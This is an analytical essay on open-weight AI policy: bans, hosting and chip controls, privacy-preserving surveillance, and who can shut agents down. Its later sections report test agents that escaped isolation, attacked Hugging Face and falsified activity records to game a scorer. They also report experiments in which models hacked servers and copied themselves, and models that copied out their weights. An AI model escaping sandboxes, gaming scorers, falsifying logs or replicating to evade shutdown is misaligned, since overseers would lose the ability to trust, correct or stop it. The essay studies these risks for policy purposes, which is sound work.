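Open models are also likely to help more before a seizure of power than after it. While courts, newspapers and opposition parties still function, they can use AI to examine contracts, find abuses and organise a response, and a coup may fail if enough of them resist. A ruler who already commands an automated army may be able to ignore them all. The fourth premise is therefore more convincing for a democracy in trouble than for the entrenched tyranny that defenders of open release fear most.

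### Restraining companies by law

If AI companies are the worry, governments could restrain them by law. Davidson and colleagues suggest many such measures. Developers would share their strongest capabilities with several independent institutions, and auditors would look for secret loyalties. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that no single person commanded enough machines to stage a coup. These measures directly address loyal machine armies and secret loyalties, which open weights do little to prevent.

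*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that dividing power in this way works only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. For example, three suppliers of military AI give little protection if they all run on one company's data centres.

Public pressure can restrain companies too. Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks, recalls that an Anthropic policy allowed its product to silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. The company reversed the policy after researchers complained, but he still objects that Anthropic assumed the decision was its to make. He proposes a well-funded research commons where scientists from many institutions could work on advanced AI, rather than "openness at all costs". He concedes that it would not match the largest companies' budgets. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says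 open models may reduce concentration in the AI industry by letting more people do research without relying on a few rich companies.

The best reply to the legal objection is that laws restrain companies only while somebody restrains the government. A president attempting a coup would control many of the officials who enforce those laws, and might use those officials to make AI companies cooperate. Howard fears that a licensing board would become one of the most powerful bodies in the world, and that the companies it regulated would gain influence over it. He would regulate dangerous uses of AI instead of its development, secure sensitive places such as chemical laboratories, and require anyone who connects AI to critical systems to disclose it.

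Howard's alternative preserves public access, but it rests on his claim that merely developing a model cannot cause harm. The break-in at Hugging Face counts against this claim, because OpenAI's experimental models caused the damage after escaping from a test environment. A rule that applied only once a company put a model into commercial use would have come too late. Howard could extend his rules to testing, but then he would be regulating part of development.

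Open weights have one advantage over laws because they keep working without the government's permission. Astral Codex Ten compares their owners to "free yeomen" rather than "corporate serfs", and says that other ways to reach that independence are fewer and harder. But the police can seize computers and arrest their owners, and a large server is hard to hide. The fifth premise is too strong as a claim about safeguards in general, but more convincing as a claim about the safeguards that remain after the courts and the legislature have failed. Legal checks are likely to do more to prevent that failure.

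The argument also gives less support to publishing future models than to keeping present ones available. The Human Rights Foundation says that the latest open models are already all any activist needs, and that newer closed models don't necessarily make personal agents much better. If so, activists could keep using the models they have even if developers never released stronger ones. Those models might be good enough for writing reports or building websites for years, but they would not be enough for hiding from surveillance or keeping out government hackers, because the AI activists need for those tasks depends on how good the government's AI has become.

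## What central oversight would have to watch and control

A government that wants to keep dangerous models away from attackers can start with measures that don't require watching everybody. It could forbid developers to publish models above some level of ability. It could make websites and cloud companies remove forbidden models, or control the chips and data centres that models need. The most drastic option is to monitor what individuals run on their computers and do in their homes. Stronger measures generally restrict more people and give the government more power over them.

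### Forbidding release

A ban on publishing the most capable models would restrict probably no more than a few dozen companies in the world, because training such a model costs billions. Officials would notice a violation without inspecting anyone's computer, since publishing a model is a public act.

The ban would hinder amateurs and small cults because they can neither train nor steal a leading model. It would not stop a hostile government, a thief who broke into a developer's servers, or anyone content with the open models already in circulation.

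Hospitals, activists and safety researchers would bear much of the burden. They could keep the models they have, but would get none above the limit. The July letter defending open models, as published by Microsoft (2026), also warns that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". Since the most permissive country sets the rule for all the others, at least the United States and China would have to take part. Amodei, writing for Anthropic, accepts that even the milder step of mandatory safety testing would have to be global. He thinks Beijing might cooperate to a limited extent, because biological weapons threaten China too. In September the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents with advanced AI, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), but these measures fall far short of a joint ban.

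Whoever set the limit would decide which models the public may own, and could set it low to protect favoured companies. American courts might restrain such a regulator. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech, probably does not protect model weights. But they think restricting open release would be a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it is published, which American courts rarely accept. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. In other kinds of licensing, these protections have included a deadline for the official's decision and quick court review.

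### Removing models from websites and the cloud

After a developer has published a model, a government can still act against the companies that distribute or host it. Tech Policy Press' *US Governments AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* points out that most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) adds that specialist firms such as Together AI and Fireworks also host open models, and competition among hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Customers would lose those low prices if the hosts had to drop a model.

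In July, American officials reportedly considered forbidding American companies to use Chinese open models. Amodei objected that such a ban would do nothing to prevent attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. It would mainly protect American AI companies, including his own, from competition. He is right about a ban on business use, but a rule against hosting, which would make Hugging Face delete a model, would at least inconvenience attackers as well as legitimate users.

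A ban might not inconvenience attackers much. Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes fit on one ordinary hard disk and take about three hours to download over a fast, one-gigabit-per-second connection, so people could share illegal copies as they share films. Most attackers would have to rent server chips to run it, but a customer who rents a bare machine can load any file onto it, and the cloud company normally doesn't look. To enforce the ban, cloud companies would have to check who their customers were or inspect what they ran, and inspection would destroy the privacy that leads a hospital to choose an open model. A small model that runs on a home computer would escape the ban altogether.

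Controls on hosting would stop impulsive and unskilled attackers but probably not a patient group with money. They would also give officials a way to remove other files they disliked. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it uses. The question is pressing because most big hosts are American, so a US government order could take a model away from users in Brazil or Kenya who had no say in the decision.

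### Controlling chips and data centres

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of their weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". Chips are the obvious candidate because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, whereas anyone can copy a file of model weights. A data centre full of these chips is also large, hot and hard to hide.

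For years Chinese laboratories avoided American limits on chip sales by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. A new American rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule could have a large effect on open models. If Moonshot loses all access to rented chips abroad, it expects to need a year or more between major releases, about twice as long as now, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

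Chip controls slow down the developers of future models but do little about an attacker with a model that is already public, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and companies have already sold many chips around the world. Amodei believes that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, but Just Security argues that controls can only delay competitors and no longer determine who leads in AI. Since most of the leading open developers are Chinese, strict chip controls would also hold back open models, even without a ban. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes these models good.

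Chip controls apply directly to manufacturers and data centres, but they give a government power over everyone who needs large amounts of computing. It could use that power to keep a terrorist group from training a model, or to deny computing to a rival country's industry.

### Watching what people run and do

If a dangerous model is already public and runs on a home computer, controls on release, hosting and chips come too late, and a government that wants to stop misuse has to know what individuals are doing. It could require every computer to report which programs it runs, or it could watch people's physical actions, as in Bostrom's panopticon. Either system would apply to everyone and give its operator the means to find any opponent.

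In a passage that Nielsen quotes, Bostrom says that the feasibility of such policing depends on how long the technology takes to use, how visible the preparations are, and whether the police can distinguish them from behaviour nobody wants to forbid. Asking a model about viruses is hard to police because it happens in private and looks like a student's homework. Growing a virus takes longer and needs equipment and materials, so watching laboratories and their suppliers may achieve more than watching computers, even if AI is the source of the danger.

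Only monitoring individuals matches Bostrom's general solution, which is to be able to stop any small group from committing any gravely illegal act, whatever the next black ball turns out to be. Limits on model releases or chips would not stop someone from building his hypothetical bomb of glass and metal. But someone worried specifically about AI doesn't need a defence against every possible invention. To justify monitoring everyone, they would have to show that AI puts mass killing within an individual's reach, that controls on release, hosting and chips can't prevent this, and that the weapon requires no rare material or specialised laboratory that a narrower check could catch. The evidence on biological weapons does not yet establish the first point, and making such a weapon still takes laboratory work.

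This conclusion could change if models and automated laboratories improve. A government that let very dangerous models spread would have fewer mild options left, so people who fear mass surveillance have some reason to accept an early limit on release.

### Where governments stood in December 2026

The United States, China and the European Union all had rules that could affect open-weight models, but none had a general ban on them.

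American policy has mostly restricted closed models. In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations but exempted open-weight models (King & Spalding, *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*). The Trump administration began to rescind the rule in May 2025 (*The Open Weight Paradox*). That August, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, suggested that the government opposed export controls on open models (Export Compliance Daily, *White House Official*, 2025).

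The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also concerned closed models. According to Lawfare, a law and national security website, it was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model in use instead of to chips. The government told one company that it needed a licence for these exports, in what Harvard Law Review calls a "secret letter issued without warning". Another Lawfare article questions whether using a model remotely counts as an export. The next day Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone could download. A release takes more than a day to prepare, so the order can hardly have caused it, but customers who had just lost access to a monitored model could now switch to an unmonitored one.

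Since then Washington has set up a system for reviewing advanced models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a de facto licensing system and reports that Washington had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found that the government had not put the Chinese developers on its trade blacklist. The American response instead consisted of bans on government purchases, technical defences by companies against distillation, and support for American open models.

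China's government has more direct power over the leading open developers. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, says that it can certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, so it must have judged the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. He explains its policy by two aims, development and security, which Chinese regulations weight equally. In a July speech, the Chinese leader Xi Jinping called for AI to be secure and controllable as well as for "open source and openness", which many people took as a promise to keep publishing models. Open models bring Chinese companies attention, investment and perhaps cloud customers, and they undercut expensive American rivals, while the risks have so far been tolerable.

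Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to clamp down on open models. He thinks a growing threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests is more likely to do so. People in China have to prove their identity to get online and to use platforms with large audiences, so the authorities could probably trace anyone who used AI to organise a revolt. The best open models also need hardware worth millions of dollars to run at full capacity. If he is right, open weights offer little protection against a government that already watches its citizens closely.

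In July, China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, according to CNAS (2026), an American security think tank. The options included forbidding public release. On 16 October the ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reports that they would cover the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would also be exempt, and exporters of open-source technology would get simplified licensing. The outright bans are narrower. They include the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve national defence, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet.

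The American order in June restricted a hosted service, which the developer can monitor and switch off. The Chinese draft would instead control transfers of the technology, which nobody can reverse. The Chinese priority makes more sense for preventing misuse, though it also protects Chinese companies' income from hosted services.

CNAS's October analysis, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, describes a potential shift away from China's long-standing support for open models. *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) predicts that the country's most powerful models are unlikely to remain downloadable. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is showing it can stop open releases without yet doing so. The consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro that same month, so open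 releases had not stopped by then.

The European Union allows powerful open models but regulates them. Its AI Act spares open-source developers some paperwork, but it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are public. The Act lets the European Commission enforce these duties from August 2026, including by demanding that a developer withdraw or recall a model. A recall could stop further official distribution of an open model in Europe but could not remove copies people had already made.

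### The case against nonproliferation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose most of this ladder in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Licences, export controls and bans on open weights limit how many people can get powerful models. They call such policies nonproliferation, and think they are hard to enforce and make society more fragile.

Criminals can ignore a licensing law, and many people already know how to train models. The cost of reaching a given level of ability also keeps falling. If the computing needed fell to a third each year, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 40 in five years. An inspector who now needs to watch a few enormous data centres would then have to watch thousands of small ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect governments to need ever harsher measures to keep such a law working.

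They argue that having only a few models would make society more fragile. If most products relied on one model, a flaw in it would expose them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Windows. A society that depended on keeping models scarce would also be badly prepared if somebody leaked the weights. They would rather strengthen defences at the points where attacks do damage.

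Tech Policy Press argues that restricting dangerous models could help even if some people evaded the restrictions. Many countries have banned guns and become safer, despite the objection that only outlaws would then have guns. Laws against copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images are also useful, though people break them. A dangerous model would likewise be harder to get if people could find it only underground.

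The comparison works well for hacking, where each prevented attack is a gain, but less well for epidemics, because one illegal copy might be enough to cause one. Even then, an attack is less likely when fewer people have the model. The risk falls by less than the number of people does, though, because those who go to the trouble of getting an illegal copy are more likely than most to want it for a crime.

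Falling costs are a strong objection to a permanent ban but a weaker one to a delay. If a limit on releases kept a dangerous ability out of general circulation for three years, defenders could use the time to prepare vaccines and repair software. Amodei says that a capable model might quickly help somebody turn a virus into a weapon, while preparing a defence takes years even in the best case.

The point about shared flaws doesn't clearly favour open models. Limiting open release would still leave several competing closed developers, and a very popular open model can also become a shared weakness, one that no developer can patch in every copy. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument about leaks. A single theft could defeat a policy of keeping weights secret, so a government with such a policy would still need other defences.

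### Surveillance that reveals very little

If a government did monitor individuals, it might not need to see most of what they do. Nielsen asks whether anyone could build "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect and suppress catastrophic threats while leaving people at least as free as they are today. By "provably" he means with very strong guarantees, mathematical where possible and practical elsewhere. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than East Germany's secret police knew about a typical citizen, yet abuses seem rare. But Apple, as he says, has no power of life and death over him, so its restraint is weak evidence of how a government would behave.

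He finds more encouragement in how badly most surveillance agencies are organised, because obvious improvements may be available. The agencies have little outside oversight, seldom divide the work among bodies with different motives, and often face no effective competition. He has not worked out a design for a better system.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has helped develop an approach called structured transparency. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a bomb-sniffing dog. An officer who opens a suitcase sees everything in it, but the dog reveals only whether it probably contains explosives. Cryptography can similarly limit what a search of records reveals. In one case, the FBI collected about 150,000 phone numbers from masts near several bank robberies to look for a phone that had been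 near more than one of them. *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum, 2014) presents a search that would find such a phone without exposing everybody else's number.

A court could use a similar search to look for someone preparing a biological attack. It might want to know who has both rented servers powerful enough for a large model and bought a suspicious combination of laboratory supplies. A cloud company holds one list of customers and a laboratory supplier holds the other.

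1. Both companies use the same public formula to turn each customer's passport number into a large number, h.
2. The cloud company picks a secret key, a. It raises each h to the power a, divides by a huge prime number and keeps only the remainder. The supplier does the same with its own secret key, b. Without the keys, nobody can feasibly work back to the passport numbers.
3. The companies shuffle and exchange their coded lists, and each applies its own key to the other's list. Because (hᵃ)ᵇ equals (hᵇ)ᵃ, a customer on both lists now has the same code on each.
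4. Both companies send the results to the court, which counts the codes that appear twice. It learns how many people match, but not who they are.
5. If there are fewer matches than the warrant allows, say ten, the court orders the companies to reverse their keys for those codes only and identify the customers. If there are thousands, the search was too broad and nobody learns any names.

The system's operators would also need oversight. A corrupt officer could plant a false purchase in a supplier's records to make an enemy match a search, so suppliers would need to sign each record when they created it, and auditors would need to check the records and the software. Lawmakers could also add a third key, held by a body that does not answer to the government, such as a privacy commissioner chosen by the opposition, so that no search could run without that body's consent. If the court also had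 to publish the number of searches and matches, the public could see whether use of the system was growing.

None of this mathematics tests whether a search has a good purpose. If investigators replaced the list of laboratory customers with a list of phones present at a protest, the same procedure would identify dissidents and protect everyone else's privacy just as well. Trask and colleagues therefore treat control over who may change the rules as a separate requirement. The protection depends on key holders who can refuse an improper search without losing their jobs, but a ruler who had taken control of the courts could replace them.

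False alarms would also limit the privacy of a system that watched everybody. Suppose software monitored 8.2 billion people, caught all 100 real plotters and wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand each year. It would flag 8.2 million innocent people, or 82,000 for every plotter, and human officers would have to look into their lives to clear them. Searching for people who match several rare facts would raise far fewer false alarms, but would find only plotters whose methods investigators had guessed beforehand.

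## Open-weight agents that no authority can shut down

Arresting a plotter does not necessarily stop software they have already started. An AI agent with a long task can keep working while its owner is asleep or in jail. Someone then needs shutdown authority, the practical power to stop a running AI system.

The developer of a closed model can shut down an agent that uses it by blocking the customer's access or stopping the servers, but the developer of an open-weight model can do neither. An agent built on public weights still runs on a physical machine, so several others may be able to stop it: the machine's owner, a company that rents the machine out, the businesses that handle the agent's payments, the electricity supplier and the police. But they have to know that the agent exists and where it is. And since nobody can recall public weights, stopping one agent doesn't prevent somebody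 from starting another.

### How a developer stopped its own agents

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much a developer can do, and how slowly it may act. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, and intended to isolate every agent from the internet and from the other agents. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face without being told to. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

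OpenAI's technical report on the incident includes a timeline. On 27 June an alarm led staff to agents using an improvised message board, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July the company took a compromised server offline, and it resumed the tests two days later. Agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack only on 20 July, the day after another alarm, and then stopped the tests. By 23 July it had also shut down the family of experimental models behind most of the attack and locked away their weights, though it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that played a smaller part, stayed in use. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

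OpenAI had complete shutdown authority throughout, yet more than three weeks passed between the June alarm and the shutdown. Someone must first notice a problem and decide that it is serious, which requires accurate records. METR found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the agents' activity records it examined. The falsified entries were small tests, apparently meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. Ending an agent's run also does not undo its work. On 19 July, a different model's agents regained control of an OpenAI server using keys and code that earlier agents had left behind.

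Hugging Face had no control over the models, but it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, a week before OpenAI acted. A victim could also cut off an open-weight agent's access, but nobody could then lock away the weights, as OpenAI did, to keep the agent from starting again somewhere else.

### Owners who refuse, hide or do not exist

An agent may keep running because its owner will not stop it. If the owner lives in a country with working courts and police, this is a fairly ordinary problem, since officers can seize the machine or order a hosting company to close the account. It is much harder to solve if the owner is a foreign government or is protected by one. A government that forbids a model would also see a dissident who runs it as an owner who refuses to stop.

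If the police cannot find the owner, they have nobody to arrest or negotiate with, but they can still trace the machine. A hosting company that learns which customer is running the agent can switch the agent off without knowing the customer's real name. A machine in somebody's home is harder to trace.

The most difficult case is an agent that keeps itself running and has no owner. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how ordinary agents could develop into this. Today's agents depend on a person who supplies the accounts and computing power. An agent that earned its own money could do without that person, but its hosting company could still switch it off. If it could also pay for copies of itself on other machines, it would survive the loss of any one machine. At the last stage, it would also change its own tools and strategy as companies and governments responded,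 and arresting its creator would not stop it.

Qu and colleagues know of no agent that has reached this last stage. A few experimental agents already hold their own cryptocurrency, but most depend on a single source of income, typically the sale of novelty coins, which one company could cut off by changing its policy. People who build agents for profit will probably want to share the earnings, for example through a common account that the creator can empty. That would give the creator some control and the police a trail to follow. An idealist or a vandal might instead give each copy its own money and keep no control over it.

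An ownerless agent could also arise without anyone planning it. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that companies train agents to be very aggressive about solving problems, or at least appearing to solve them. Extra computing power could usually help an agent with a hard task, just as knowing how the scoring worked could help the agents at OpenAI do better on their test.

### What an agent needs to survive without an owner

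An ownerless agent needs a copy of a capable model's weights, a way to obtain the computing power to run it (such as an income), and a way to survive when people shut down some of its copies. Open release supplies the weights, which the agent can download again whenever it needs to. An agent running on a closed model would have to steal its weights from a company that guards them.

Computing power is a bigger obstacle, particularly for the best models. Kimi K3 needs a rack of server chips, and few people leave a rack unattended. Smaller models can run on a single server chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so the agents that could spread most easily are the less capable ones.

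There is little evidence that an agent could earn enough to cover its running costs. Qu and colleagues mention one that reportedly earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. The developer of another system reports running costs of about $1 an hour, or $168 a week. An agent with those earnings and costs would make a profit of only about $32 a week. Leading agents of 2025 succeeded only 2.5 per cent of the time on a set of real freelance projects. But models have improved a great deal since then, and an agent would need only one profitable line of work, which might be fraud.

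An agent may find it easier to rent and pay for servers than to earn the money for them. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) presents software that rents its own servers, pays in bitcoin and starts copies of itself, which inherit the original's economic settings. The paper reports tests on replicas of the bitcoin network and the server market, so these tests cannot show how real hosting companies would react.

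### What replication tests have found

In 2024 METR described "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a distinct kind of threat. In 2025 AISI published RepliBench, which splits the problem into 20 groups of tasks that cover obtaining model weights, obtaining money and computing power, installing a copy, and keeping it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading closed model, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups with ten attempts at each task.

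UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracked 11 of these task groups over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and two models had passed 60 per cent by the summer of 2025. Models did best at simplified versions of getting money and computing power and worst at installing copies of themselves and keeping access to the machines. AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had not seen one spontaneously try to replicate itself.

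RepliBench tested each skill separately. In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told an agent to break into a server and install a working copy of an open model there, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. The results below leave out runs in which the model refused, which is reasonable for the open models because users can train refusals away.

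| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 (closed) | May 2025 | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open) | 2026 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 2026 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | March 2026 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | February 2026 | 81% |

The open models copied themselves, while the closed models installed a copy of an open model because they had no access to their own weights. In a separate demonstration, Air and colleagues gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B, running on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the copy in Finland made one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

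These servers were easy targets. The researchers gave each one a simple flaw, no active defences and the chips to run the model, and told the agent where the servers were. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable machines would probably be the main obstacle on the real internet, where few servers have such chips. But the researchers did not tune the models for the job, and open models have since become much better at hacking. The experiment shows that an open model can complete every technical step in favourable conditions, but not that it could sustain itself for a month.

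It also doesn't show that a model would try this without instructions. Air and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which models tried to copy themselves, but mostly in situations that invited it. For example, Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials after researchers had trained it on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5 per cent without that training. A criminal doesn't need a model to have this tendency, because they can instruct it to copy itself.

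Anthropic and OpenAI have both dropped conditions on self-replication from their safety policies, according to Air and colleagues. Anthropic's policy used to require stronger safeguards for any model that could replicate by itself, and OpenAI's used to count replication among the abilities that could delay a release.

### When copies spread faster than people remove them

Qu and colleagues say that a population of agents can persist if new copies start faster than people take old ones down. Suppose there are 100 copies. Each day the population grows by 5 per cent through copying and loses 4 per cent to takedowns, a net gain of 1 per cent. After t days the number of copies is

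100 × (1 + 0.05 − 0.04)^t.

After a year there are about 3,800 copies. A modest improvement in defence reverses this growth. If defenders remove 6 per cent a day instead of 4, the population shrinks by 1 per cent a day and only about three copies are left after a year.

Defenders would still succeed only slowly. At 6 per cent, they need about 15 months to get the expected number of copies below one, and at 10 per cent about 90 days. Even then, somebody with the public weights could start again.

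The example assumes that both rates stay the same all year and that the copies never run short of machines or money. Renting chips for 3,800 copies at $1 to $2 an hour each would cost roughly $90,000 to $180,000 a day, unless the copies stole the computing power. Very few businesses earn that much without attracting attention, so growth would probably slow well before the end of the year.

It also assumes that defenders remove copies at a slow, steady rate. The copies share weights and much of their software, so a method that detects one might detect most of them. But if a sweep removed 90 per cent of the copies in one day and the rest grew by 1 per cent a day, their number would recover in only about 230 days. The agents might also change their behaviour after the first sweep, which would make a second less effective.

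Nobody has measured either rate outside a laboratory. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while the median company takes ten days to detect an intruder. If copying speed were the only limit, growth would be far faster than 5 per cent a day. Actual growth would depend mostly on how many vulnerable machines with the right chips an agent could find or afford.

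### Whether defenders would have time

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks defenders would have a good chance because the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones. If the closed models reliably did what people wanted and the open ones turned dangerous, the closed ones would have those months to warn people, prepare and plan a strategy. He expects defenders to have the advantage even after that.

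The growth example gives this some support, because stronger AI would only have to raise the rate of removal slightly above the rate of copying. But a lead of a few months helps only if people use it, and OpenAI let more than three weeks pass after its own monitoring raised an alarm. In a statement by more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) put the lead at 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability.

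Alexander's reply also depends on closed models being trustworthy, and he admits that nobody yet knows how to ensure this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on closed models at one of the leading companies. If the strongest models misbehave too, defenders can't count on them to protect against weaker ones.

Alexander would not spend political effort on restricting open models before something goes wrong. Governments are reluctant to prepare for disasters but react strongly to small ones, so he expects them to ban open models after the first serious attacks. This is plausible for ordinary hacking but less reassuring for self-sustaining agents, because a ban would not stop the copies already running. Much depends on whether the first outbreak is weak enough to contain. Alexander accepts that waiting would be foolish with a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it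 was ready to strike. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the attack's outside investigators calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

### Who should hold the switch

A government could prevent ownerless agents from spreading if it had a switch that stopped every copy of any model. But it could also use the switch to stop the models that a newspaper was using to investigate the president, or that an opposition party relied on a week before an election. The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June worked only because one company controlled both models. A universal switch would extend that power to models on people's own machines, and a hacker who gained control of it could disable hospitals that relied on AI.

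Hugging Face's experience is a reason to want some models that outsiders can't restrict. After closed models refused to help, its staff ran an open model on the company's own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and finished in hours what would usually take days. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack, though it does not oppose safeguards on closed models.

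The case for keeping some way to stop every system is that all other safeguards can fail. Developers may miss a danger in testing, training may produce behaviour they did not intend, and an owner may give a careless instruction. People can recover from such mistakes if they can turn the system off, but if nobody can stop it, even the person who made the mistake cannot correct it. At OpenAI, the barriers between the agents and the internet failed and the first alarms did not lead to a shutdown, but stopping the tests and the main model finally worked.

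These two concerns conflict less than they seem to, because a dissident's agent can obey its owner's command to stop without obeying the government's. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues include interruptibility, the ability to stop an agent while it is running, among their ten principles for managing agents. Defenders of open weights want citizens to have AI that nobody can take away from them. An agent that obeys nobody gives no citizen any independence, so their argument does not support letting such agents run.

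It is hard to act against ownerless agents without also exposing people who have good reasons to hide. Qu and colleagues suggest that hosting companies watch for unusual patterns of automated renting and that some services check whether a customer is human. They would also let courts freeze an agent's money and keep the people who enable or profit from an agent liable for harm. But no bank or court can block a cryptocurrency wallet directly, so a freeze works only where the agent deals with a company that obeys the court. A hosting company also cannot easily distinguish an ownerless agent from an activist using a false name unless it checks identities, which the activist fears.

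Qu and colleagues conclude that central control "affects prevalence, not existence". But in the growth example prevalence determines survival, because a population that loses copies faster than it makes them dies out. Hundreds of hosting companies, each able to cut off its own customers on a local court's order, might remove enough copies even if no single authority could shut down every copy. The companies would act more slowly than one authority would, and some would refuse to help, but a would-be tyrant would have to control companies and courts in many countries to use them against an opponent.

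## Comparing an entrenched tyranny with a mass-casualty attack

Publishing a powerful model may make an attack more likely and a tyranny less likely. Whether that trade is worth making depends on how bad each disaster would be. An attack could kill five people or everybody, and a tyranny could last ten years in one country or forever across the whole world. A fair comparison therefore has to pick specific cases and ask the same questions about each: how many people it affects, how much each person loses, how long it lasts, how likely society is to recover, and how likely it is to happen.

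Three of the five cases below are attacks. The first kills 30 million people, which is about Greenblatt's figure for COVID-19 deaths. The second kills 1.23 billion people, or 15 per cent of humanity, which is Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The third kills everyone. The other two cases are tyrannies, one over a country of 100 million people and one over the whole world.

This comparison measures both harms in years of life. It assumes that each person killed would have lived another 30 years, that tyranny removes a tenth of the value of each year someone lives under it, and that each tyranny lasts 50 years. All three numbers are illustrative.

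| Case | People affected | Loss for each | Duration | Chance of recovery | Total loss in life-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 30 million | 30 years | A few years | High | 0.9 billion |
| Attack at Bostrom's threshold | 1.23 billion | 30 years | Perhaps decades | Probably good | 37 billion |
| Extinction | 8.2 billion | 30 years | Permanent | None | 246 billion |
| National tyranny | 100 million | A tenth of each year | 50 years | Fairly good | 0.5 billion |
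| World tyranny | 8.2 billion | A tenth of each year | 50 years | Disputed | 41 billion |

On these assumptions, a 50-year world tyranny is slightly worse than the sudden death of 1.23 billion people and about 46 times as bad as the pandemic. The national tyranny is less bad than the pandemic. People can flee a national tyranny, and foreign armies sometimes overthrow one. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet".

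The table leaves out the people tyrants kill. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, totalitarian regimes killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century, and perhaps more than 100 million, though none ruled the world. If a world tyranny killed a quarter of its subjects, as the Khmer Rouge did in Cambodia, the deaths alone would amount to about 62 billion lost life-years.

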